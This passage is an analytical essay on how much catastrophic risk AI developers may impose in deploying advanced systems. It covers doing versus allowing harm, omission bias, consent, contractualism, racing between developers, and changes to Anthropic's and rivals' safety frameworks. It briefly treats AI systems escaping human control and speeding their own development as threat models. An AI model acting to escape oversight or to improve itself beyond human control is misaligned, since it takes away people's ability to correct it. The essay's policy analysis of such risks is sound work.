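One could instead ignore every probability below some limit, such as one in a million. This stops Pascal's mugger, but a developer could exploit it by considering each release separately. A thousand releases, each with a risk just under one in a million, would together carry a risk of almost one in a thousand. Anyone who uses such a limit should apply it to the whole series of releases, and apply the same limit to the dangers of holding them back.

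## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

The break-even formula gives a death caused by an AI system the same weight as a death the system would have prevented. Many people think causing a death is worse. They may also think it is wrong for a developer to risk other people's lives without their agreement, however good the odds. Both beliefs can lower the acceptable deployment risk, by an amount that depends on how much people stand to gain.

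### Causing deaths and allowing them

A developer whose system kills people does harm, while a developer that withholds a cure allows a disease to go on killing, much as a bystander might allow a swimmer to drown. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, think the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not matter morally in itself. Almost all their opponents think it does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*.

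The philosopher James Rachels tried to show in 1975 that there is no moral difference between killing and letting die, using two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith. Warren Quinn replied that an unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to rescue can be equally bad, but that it takes much more to justify a killing. Quinn's claim is the relevant one for AI, because a developer who launches a system to save lives has a justification, which may or may not be strong enough.

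One can express the stricter standard by giving deaths caused by a launch k times the weight of deaths allowed by not launching. As before, d is the deployment risk, p the risk of catastrophe without a launch, and g the gain from success. The two options come out equal when

(1 − d) × g + p = d × k

which gives

break-even risk = (g + p) / (g + k)

| Chance of catastrophe without a launch (p) | Gain from success (g) | Break-even risk, k = 1 | Break-even risk, k = 10 |
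|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 0.01 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0.5 (life expectancy rises from 40 to 60 years) | 33% | 4.8% |
| 0 | 34 (from 40 to 1,400 years) | 97% | 77% |

Counting a caused death ten times as much as an allowed one makes the limit about ten times stricter when the gain is small. It makes much less difference for someone who expects to live for 1,400 years. That person's limit would fall to 1% only if a caused death counted about 3,400 times as much as an allowed one.

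The pattern is similar when people can wait. If the aim is to prevent extinction, a weight of 10 cuts the break-even risk from 1% to 0.1%, assuming that safety improves by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, so a system that starts at a 20% risk should wait 53 years instead of 30. For people now alive who could gain 1,360 years of life, the break-even risk falls only from 19% to 15%, and the wait grows from 3.5 months to 2.6 years.

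Withholding AI is a clearer case of allowing harm when a developer does it than when a government does. A developer that doesn't release its own system is like someone who declines to help, while a government that forbids a willing developer to release one is more like someone who removes a safety net that another person has put up. Matthew Hanser thinks that preventing a rescue is no worse than failing to carry one out, unless the means of rescue belong to someone else, as they would here. Barry and Øverland place preventing a rescue between doing and allowing harm. On either view, a ban needs a better justification than a developer's own restraint. Supporters of a ban can answer that the government would also be protecting people from the developer.

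A developer may also have caused some of the danger it now wants to remove. Jason Hanna imagines someone who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the victim. Keeping quiet seems worse than letting a stranger die, though not as bad as a second killing. If criminals use a company's earlier model to design pathogens, the company's failure to stop them should therefore count as worse than an ordinary failure to help. But Hanna thinks it would be wrong for the poisoner to run over an unconscious person to deliver the warning in time, even if five people are about to drink the tea. By that reasoning, the harm done by a company's old products does little to justify releasing a dangerous new one.

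Mogensen and MacAskill object that distinguishing between causing and allowing harm would paralyse everyone, because almost anything people do might cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. Charlotte Unruh replies that causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the behaviour raises someone's risk in advance. An AI launch with a 1% chance of extinction raises that risk in the short term, since a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has only about a 0.07% chance of dying in a year. But if the launch ended ageing, that person's chance of dying within 100 years would fall from nearly 100% to about 8%, including the risk of extinction from the launch.

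### Omission bias

Some psychologists think the distinction often reflects a mistake. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu completely but might kill some children. Participants marked the highest vaccine death rate, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, at which they would vaccinate their own child, and the highest at which they would support a law requiring vaccination.

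Anyone who only wanted to minimise the chance of death would accept any rate below 10. The 20 participants accepted 5.5 on average for their own child and 5.8 for the law. Those averages imply that they counted a death from the vaccine about 1.8 times as much as a death from the flu. A weight of 1.8 would lower the 33% limit in the table to 22%, a much smaller change than a weight of 10 produces. People differ widely, however. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that some participants would accept no risk from the vaccine.

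Two variations help to explain the reluctance. When the deaths came from the vaccine failing to work, rather than from its side effects, participants accepted a rate of 7.1 for their own child. They apparently objected more to causing a death than to the death itself. When told that only some children were susceptible to the side effects, and that nobody could tell which, they accepted only 4.4, although the overall risk was the same. Ritov and Baron attribute the lower figure to a habit of holding back when information is missing, even if nobody can get it. The habit may be more sensible with AI, because people can sometimes find the missing information during a delay.

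The experiment was small, and the size of the effect is uncertain. Ritov and Baron wrote that most participants in their studies showed no bias, but later reported that most answered well below 9. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether such studies reveal either an omission or a bias. The wider finding has better support. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found a moderate overall effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgements of blame than for decisions, and there was some sign that journals had favoured positive results.

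Evidence that people treat acts and omissions differently cannot show that this is a mistake, so Ritov and Baron add a moral argument. Imagine that someone must either kill five people or let ten die, with the victims drawn at random from the same population. Everyone in that population is less likely to die if the five are killed, so everyone would prefer that. This argument is persuasive when one option is clearly less risky for everyone. With AI, people disagree about whether deploying or not deploying is less risky, and the young and the old have different amounts to lose.

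Another reply is that officials and companies have duties that bystanders lack. A health minister who lets an epidemic spread, for example, cannot excuse herself by saying that she did not start it. In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) varied whether the person responsible and the victim were, for instance, strangers or friends. Participants judged harmful acts worse than harmful omissions, but the gap was smaller in roles with more responsibility.

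These duties do not all favour launching. A government must protect its citizens, so k may be close to 1 when it weighs their deaths. A company has a strong duty not to kill people and no general duty to cure them, so its k should be higher. American law similarly held manufacturers liable for injuries from a vaccine, but not for failing to produce one. In 1987 the only American maker of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus set aside 70% of the vaccine's price for legal claims, although only 1 in 310,000 doses caused permanent injury. Ritov and Baron think the law's distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it was irrelevant.

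If duties differ in this way, a government could be justified in ordering a launch that a company had no right to choose. But a government's special duty is mainly to its own citizens, and an extinction risk also falls on billions of foreigners. The government has no more right than the company to endanger them.

### Consent and a fair system of risk

Unlike patients who choose an operation, humanity has not chosen to build superintelligence. Bostrom has answered that analysing the trade-offs can inform a decision without settling who should make it. That justifies doing the analysis, but it does not justify a developer acting on it alone. Häggström wants the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not ask for everyone's consent, because he says requiring it would amount to a blanket prohibition.

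Everyday life would be impossible if every risk needed unanimous consent. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that any resident could then stop everyone else from driving in town, and anyone who breathed the smoke could veto a neighbour's coal fire. If every option carries some risk and everyone has a veto, people can block every option.

Hansson still starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, but proposes that others may override it only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" from which the exposed person also benefits. He rejects weighing total benefits against total risks because that lets one person endanger another for his own gain. Requiring every risk to benefit each person exposed to it is too strict and would again forbid most driving. He therefore considers whole systems of risk-taking, in which people accept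 dangers from one another's cars and factories because they all benefit from the arrangement. The system must also be equitable, because otherwise one class could do all the dangerous work and gain almost nothing.

The burden of justification therefore changes. Hansson (2000) explains in *Seven Myths of Risk* that a risk analyst normally has to show that a risk is acceptable in total, but would instead have to show why it is acceptable to expose a particular person, Ms Smith, to it.

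An AI launch that could kill everyone exposes everyone to the same risk, so whether it passes Hansson's test depends mostly on who would benefit. Suppose a successful launch produces a treatment that raises life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years, but only one person in a hundred gets it. Average life expectancy still rises as long as the risk is below 25%. At a risk of 10%, however, 99 people in every hundred would lose four years of life expectancy and get nothing in return, so the launch fails the test. The same launch could pass if everyone had secure access to the treatment.

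Under this rule, the person with the least to gain effectively sets the limit. A developer would also need to make the distribution credible before the launch, since nobody can compensate the victims of extinction. Theories of rights give a reason to have a risk threshold. Hansson notes that they have to permit some very small risks, or nobody could drive, but contain no method for deciding how small.

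### What each person could reject

Contractualism, associated mainly with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also requires us to consider people one at a time. An action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and their objections cannot be added together. On this view, saving one person from death is therefore better than sparing any number of people a headache.

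Contractualists disagree about when to assess the objections. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes an example by Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die if they all receive it.

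Scanlon originally judged the choice by its outcome. If the children get the second vaccine, at least one of them is almost certain to die from the virus, and that child's objection is stronger than an objection to a paralysed leg, so Scanlon would choose the first. Frick looks at each child's prospects before the vaccine is given. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the second vaccine gives every child an expected value of 9.99, so on his view it is the better choice. Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick.

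Rüger objects that Frick's method makes too much depend on whether we know who will be harmed. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either kill the one in the weakest box or permanently injure the other 25, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see who is in the weakest box, under contractualism we should save her. If the boxes are opaque instead, each hostage has better prospects if the villain kills the unknown person (9.62 compared with 9.52), so Frick's method permits letting that person die, but Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should matter.

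The objection applies to an AI system that is certain to help criminals kill some people whom nobody can yet identify. It is weaker against a system that might kill everyone, because no unidentified group would be dying for the benefit of the rest.

Contractualism is less cautious about AI than one might expect. Frick's version permits a launch that improves everyone's prospects. Suppose instead that a launch would cure a dying 20-year-old but do nothing for healthy ones. Without the launch, the patient loses a whole life, while each healthy person faces a chance d of the same loss if it goes ahead. The patient would also face that risk once cured, so the patient has the stronger objection whenever d is below 50%. Because contractualism does not allow objections to be added together, one such patient could outweigh eight billion people. If causing a death counted ten times as much as allowing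 one, the limit would fall to 9%, which is still high.

Scanlon's earlier version does not clearly forbid the launch either. Some people will certainly die if the developer withholds a cure, while the launch will probably kill nobody. Even if one ignores how unlikely the catastrophe is, people on both sides lose their lives, and under contractualism the number of deaths on each side does not matter.

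*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) argues that judging by outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, while judging by prospects risks turning contractualism into ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Apart from the deaths themselves, both versions count the end of humanity only as a loss to people who personally care about it. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than billions of separate deaths will need another theory to explain why.

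### The old, the sick and the young

Even if everyone agreed on the facts, they would want different launch dates. The table assumes that an 80-year-old can expect nine more years of life and a 20-year-old can expect 60. The last column gives the risk at which each should stop waiting if safety improves by 10% a year and success brings a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

| Person | Now or never: launch brings 1,400 years | Now or never: launch adds 10 years | Able to wait for 1,400 years |
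|---|---|---|---|
| 80-year-old | 99% | 53% | 52% |
| World average (40 years left) | 97% | 20% | 19% |
| 20-year-old | 96% | 14% | 14% |

If the only choice is between launching now for a 1,400-year life and never launching, age hardly affects how much risk a person should accept. When waiting is possible, an 80-year-old should launch at almost four times the risk that a 20-year-old would accept. The real gap is wider, because the formula spreads a young person's risk of dying evenly over time, but very little of it falls in the next few decades.

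Bostrom observes that policy analysts often give extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off. He argues that this weighting would favour an earlier launch, because poor and unhappy people have less to lose and more to gain, and old and sick people can't wait for better odds. He also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, because their lives are shorter.

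The result depends on what makes someone badly off. The old have the stronger claim if it is having few years left, and the young do if it is having lived only a few years so far. Bostrom rejects the second idea with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment, when there is only one dose. The 10-year-old's claim to it does not seem stronger. He prefers to compare total lifespans, which again favours the old in rich countries because young people there can expect decades of medical progress. He leaves the answer for poor countries open.

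He also considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. This view favours a later launch. On this view, a 75-year-old would lose little in a catastrophe, while a child could lose nearly everything. Suppose a 20-year-old can expect to live 47 of the 50 years before 70. A successful launch could add at most three years that count, so unless life also became much better, the break-even risk would be 6% instead of 96%.

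Bostrom replies that people confuse old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with it. He sees no reason why life would stop being valuable at 70 if AI restored health and vigour. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, which found that more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle whether a child has a stronger claim to reach 70 than an adult has to reach 700.

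His way of identifying the worst-off is also a problem, because he looks at how long people would live without AI. A launch that killed everyone would end some lives at the age of five, and those children would be worse off than almost anybody who dies of old age. Concern for the worst-off can therefore favour caution if priority goes to whoever ends up with the shortest life, rather than to those with the poorest prospects beforehand.

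### Who may decide

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Unlike a risk threshold, the statement requires public agreement as well as safety, so even a system that scientists considered safe could not be developed until the public agreed.

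The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults from that autumn. About 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted development to go ahead as fast as possible. This is strong evidence that Americans have not already agreed to the risk, though the survey covers only one country and comes from an organisation with a position on the issue.

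The survey is less useful for setting a limit, because "proven safe" can mean a risk of one in a hundred or one in a billion. Asking people for a number might not help much, because their answers could depend heavily on the wording, as the public's estimates of extinction risk did in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. A choice between concrete options would probably be more informative. For example, a survey could ask people to choose between a launch now and a launch in ten years, and give the expected deaths under each.

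A company's leaders are badly placed to accept a risk on everyone else's behalf. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profit and glory, so they could reasonably want to take a risk that isn't worth taking for most people exposed to it. Experts can estimate the danger, but Hansson argues that their job is to investigate facts and options, not to make the decision. He adds that the public has good reason to allow for the chance that experts are wrong.

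A majority vote would be fairer than a decision by a company, but it has limits. Around a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and they would have no vote despite having the most years to lose. A healthy majority could also vote for a delay that dying people would not survive. Both Häggström's proposal and the institute's statement require public consent to launch AI but not to delay it. This difference is easy to defend if causing deaths is worse than allowing them. Someone who thinks they are equally bad would have to require public consent for a delay as well.

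## When other developers will deploy anyway

A developer that withholds a dangerous AI system protects people only from that system. If a rival releases a similar one a month later, the public faces much the same danger without having agreed to it. Some developers therefore argue that their own release adds little danger, because others will impose the risk anyway. In this version of the argument from inaction, the danger of holding back comes from careless competitors rather than from disease or war.

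### From "others will do it" to "ours adds little"

A developer's marginal risk is the chance of catastrophe if it releases its system minus the chance if it does not. As before, d is the deployment risk of its own system. Let r be the risk from rivals' systems if the developer holds back, and r′ the risk from them if it goes ahead. If each system could cause a catastrophe independently of the others, then

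marginal risk = (r′ − r) + d × (1 − r′)

The table assumes that the developer's system carries a 1% risk and that rivals' systems carry a 5% risk if the developer holds back.

| Effect of the release on rivals | Rivals' risk after the release | Marginal risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | +0.95 |
| They hurry and cut corners | 7% | +2.93 |
| They become more careful | 3% | −1.03 |

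If a developer's release doesn't affect what rivals do, the rivals' 5% chance of causing a catastrophe barely reduces the 1% risk that the release adds. The release would add little risk only if rivals were almost certain to cause a catastrophe anyway, or if its system posed the same danger as theirs, so that one could substitute for the other. For example, terrorists who can already get instructions for a pathogen from one model gain little from a second. But two systems that might each escape human control are separate risks. The argument that a release adds little risk because rivals will deploy anyway is therefore much stronger for misuse than for loss of control.

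Even for misuse, the argument that others will deploy anyway holds only under three conditions. First, rivals must intend to release their systems. If there is a 70% chance that a rival will release an equivalent system, and the risk of catastrophic misuse is 5%, the developer's release still adds 1.5 percentage points of risk (30% of 5%). Second, the rivals' systems must be at least as dangerous, because a weaker or better-guarded model would not give terrorists the same help. Third, the developer's release must not hasten theirs. If a rival is a year behind, an early release also takes away a year in which nobody could misuse such a system.

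Hastening rivals can matter more than the system's own danger, since a rise in rivals' risk from 5% to 7% triples the marginal risk in the table. A release that lowered rivals' risk enough would be safer than restraint, and Dario Amodei claims something like this for Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's safety practices attract staff and customers, so other companies copy them. His evidence is mostly about recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

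Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards better practices and a race towards superintelligence. He considers even the best practices woefully inadequate. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is uncertain whether a leading developer's release raises or lowers the total risk.

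### How small shares add up

Suppose five developers each release a system with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Each developer can truthfully say that it accounts for only a fifth of this risk, and that the risk would still be about 3.9% if it withdrew. If each developer releases two such systems a year for five years, the total risk reaches about 40%.

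The problem is worse when the systems are interchangeable. Suppose any one of the five models would give the same terrorist group the same help, and the chance of catastrophe is 1% whether one model is available or all five. Each developer's marginal risk is then zero, because the other four models are enough. The five marginal risks add up to zero, even though the developers have together created a 1% risk that would not exist if all of them had held back. Marginal risk correctly describes what one developer can change while the others stay as they are, but it does not measure the total risk the industry imposes.

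In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed cases with this structure and concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference on its own. On his view, a developer is not excused just because its rivals would have done the same damage. People who judge each act only by its own effects will excuse the developer, but they still have a strong reason to want a rule that binds all five.

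Marginal limits also fail over time if the baseline includes the latest release. If a regulator lets each new system add up to half a percentage point to the yearly chance of catastrophe, compared with the most dangerous system already on the market, each release can raise the baseline for the next.

| Release | Risk added to the previous release | Risk added to a world without these systems |
|---|---|---|
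| First | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Second | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Fifth | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Tenth | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

Every release passes, and the risk grows tenfold. A fixed baseline prevents this. If the regulator instead allowed at most one point more risk than in a world without these systems, the third release would fail. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in one place, its definition of when a model could replace scarce weapons experts. Its example is a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

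### A race between two developers

Developers may understand all this and still deploy. Suppose two developers can each release a system now or delay for safety work. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if both delay, 6% if only one releases now and 10% if both do. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 to each developer, the expected loss to each is 2, 6 or 10, respectively. A developer that releases now while the other delays also takes business worth 8 from the other.

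| | B delays | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A: −2, B: −2 | A: −14, B: 2 |
| **A proceeds** | A: 2, B: −14 | A: −10, B: −10 |

A is better off by 4 if it proceeds, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore proceed and end up with −10, although both would prefer the −2 from a joint delay, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

The dilemma depends on how much the developers mind a catastrophe. Proceeding adds four percentage points of risk and wins business worth 8, so a developer benefits only if it puts the loss from a catastrophe at less than 200 (8 / 0.04). If both developers put the loss at 300, each would delay even if the other did not. A company that counted everyone's deaths, and not just its own losses, would presumably use a far higher number. Commercial pressure can explain why companies race, but a company that claims to act for humanity cannot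 justify racing on those grounds.

A better justification is that the rival is more dangerous. Suppose A is careful, B is careless, and A cares only about the total risk:

| | B delays | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 2% | 12% |
| **A proceeds** | 4% | 10% |

If B deploys, A lowers the total risk from 12% to 10% by deploying too, perhaps because A keeps customers who would otherwise use B's system. A should therefore deploy if B does and delay if B delays. This conclusion depends mostly on the 12% estimate. If the risk were only 8% when B deployed alone, A should delay whatever B did. A also has a financial motive to believe the 12% figure.

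A developer that holds back can still reduce the risk when others don't. If it has a long lead, it can use part of that lead for safety work and resume before anyone catches up. If each system adds its own risk, withdrawing one lowers the total. Restraint by the leader also slows rivals that learn from its products, and a pause that sets a developer back might persuade a government to restrain everyone. Restraint helps least when a careless rival is close behind and quickly takes the developer's customers.

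### Anthropic's change of baseline

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In it, the company defined levels of AI capability, listed the safeguards each level required, and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) assessment by Williams and Freund.

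Anthropic's promise always had an exception based on what rivals did. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second, it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have had to press the US government to act.

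On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0. It explains the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The company had previously committed to bringing its own models' absolute risk down to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It now holds that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company's policy page, updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), still lists version 3.4 as the latest.

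Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises, for example, that once AI can replace scarce weapons experts, it will have protections at least as strong as its present ones, such as filters that block dangerous requests. It recommends that every developer go further and make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own.

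Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker ones, and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches might lead to the same safeguards if Anthropic had perfect information about its rivals. But Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not know enough to tell which situation it is in, and its safeguards will then depend on the default.

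Anthropic's commitments about competitors concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it coincides with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that automated research plausibly caused.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
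| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments resemble the careful developer's conditional policy in the second payoff table. They leave out the case in which one careless competitor is close behind, so Anthropic has not promised to delay in the situation that motivated the change. It remains free to pause, as it made explicit in version 3.1, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

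Anthropic has also set conditions for using the marginal-risk argument. These apply when it judges that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to that risk. It must then describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It includes this analysis in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months.

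The chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors. These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly. But none of the approvers represents the public, which would bear the risk, and Anthropic sets no limit on absolute risk that applies regardless of what its rivals do.

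### The dispute over the pause commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the old commitment was a mistake even as a way to reduce risk. Anthropic thought its models might soon reach levels for which the old policy required security against attacks by states. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without stopping development, possibly for years. He also thinks the commitment distorted the company's judgement, because the prospect of a forced pause put staff under great pressure to find that a model had not crossed a threshold.

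Karnofsky doubts that if one company paused, others would follow. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat the pause as an opportunity. Such a company may prefer an open race to a joint delay. If so, its situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, and no voluntary bargain can satisfy everyone. This is a reason for government rules, and Karnofsky agrees that companies cannot be left to handle the problem alone.

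Karnofsky expects a long period in which developers can show neither that a system is safe nor that it is dangerous. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer convincingly rule out that its newest model would help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky fears that a company that paused at the start of such a period would seem to be raising a false alarm. This is a good objection to pausing automatically once a company can no longer show that its system is safe, but a weaker one to pause commitments in general, since a company could commit to pausing only on stronger evidence of danger.

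Williams and Freund started out hostile to the new policy and became more favourable as they studied it. They compare three things Anthropic could have done:

- keep the commitment and really pause, which in the company's view would have cost it its ability to do safety research;
- keep the commitment and use the exception, which would have rewarded it for calling its marginal risk small;
- drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more about the risks.

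They prefer the last, and they value the Risk Reports because they also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a published report that admits a high risk and justifies going ahead would cause much less alarm. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the greater openness. If the problem is a lack of collective action, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had by early 2026.

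Some harsher critics say that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, and that people had chosen careers on that understanding. They argue that a promise means little if the company can rewrite it once it becomes burdensome. Another objection is that a cautious company can stop being cautious. If a developer matches a reckless rival step for step, it is no longer the careful one and cannot keep using its carefulness as the reason to stay in front. A defender can reply that two developers may advance equally fast with very different safeguards. That reply is fair as long as the safeguards actually differ, and outsiders need some way to check that they do.

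Events in late 2026 give Karnofsky's side some support. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress on safety was too slow. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. So Anthropic held back without a rule forcing it to. But a delay of weeks sets a leading company back far less than the pause of years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

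### Rivals in other developers' rules

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allows the company to lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

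Unlike Anthropic since February 2026, OpenAI starts from its full safeguards and needs a reason to relax them. The condition that it stay more protective than the competitor is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company can easily be more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards. If every developer used the same exception, they could all relax their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. The test of overall risk is also a marginal test, so, as in the five-developer example, every developer can pass it while the total risk is still too high.

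The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are looser. The company presents its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It doesn't promise to announce when it relaxes a safeguard for this reason, or to remain more careful than its least careful rival.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to setting a limit on absolute risk. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to proceed with a model only if the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, with no exception for when a rival is reckless. However, each company proposes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so how strict the rule is depends on how closely European officials examine those criteria. A strict rule could also keep a careful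 signatory out of the European market while a company that had not signed stayed in, unless officials held both to the same standard under the EU's AI Act.

### Slowing everyone at once

All these clauses take rivals' behaviour as given. During 2026, people inside the AI companies increasingly tried to change it. In June, Anthropic urged AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government for ways to slow AI development if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 12 September, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within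 nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Such statements suggest that the leading developers prefer a joint delay to an open race, but they do not remove the incentive to proceed while others delay. In the first payoff table, a fine of more than 4 on any developer that proceeds would remove it, because each developer would then be better off delaying whatever the other did. A government can impose such a fine, but companies usually cannot do so on their own.

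On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation of this kind. His most specific proposal would bar developers from using a new frontier model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. The aim is to stop AI systems from speeding up their own development beyond human control. Amodei also discussed limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and bans on training or releasing a model until its safeguards are ready. He was more enthusiastic about the bans because they reward companies for making their technology safer.

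Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, as an experiment it may extend. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace with competitors. The payoff table predicts such a gap, since a company can favour a long wait for everyone and still expect to lose too much by waiting alone.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such waits using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by just over one month. The delays aren't longer because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The table combines these delays with two rates of safety progress. The faster rate comes from Gan's scenario in which a company devotes all its computing power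 to safety, which a waiting period would not require.

| Length of wait | Delay to superintelligence | A 20% deployment risk falls to, at 10% a year | Or to, if it halves every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | 19.8% | 15.0% |
| 60 days | 126 days | 19.3% | 7.4% |

About 21 million people, or 0.27% of the world's population, die of all causes in 126 days. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, the 60-day wait would still save more lives in expectation than it lost, because at the slower rate it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.7 percentage points. If the starting risk were 1% instead of 20%, the same wait would lower it by only 0.03 points, and would be worthwhile only if superintelligence prevented no more than about an eighth of ordinary deaths.

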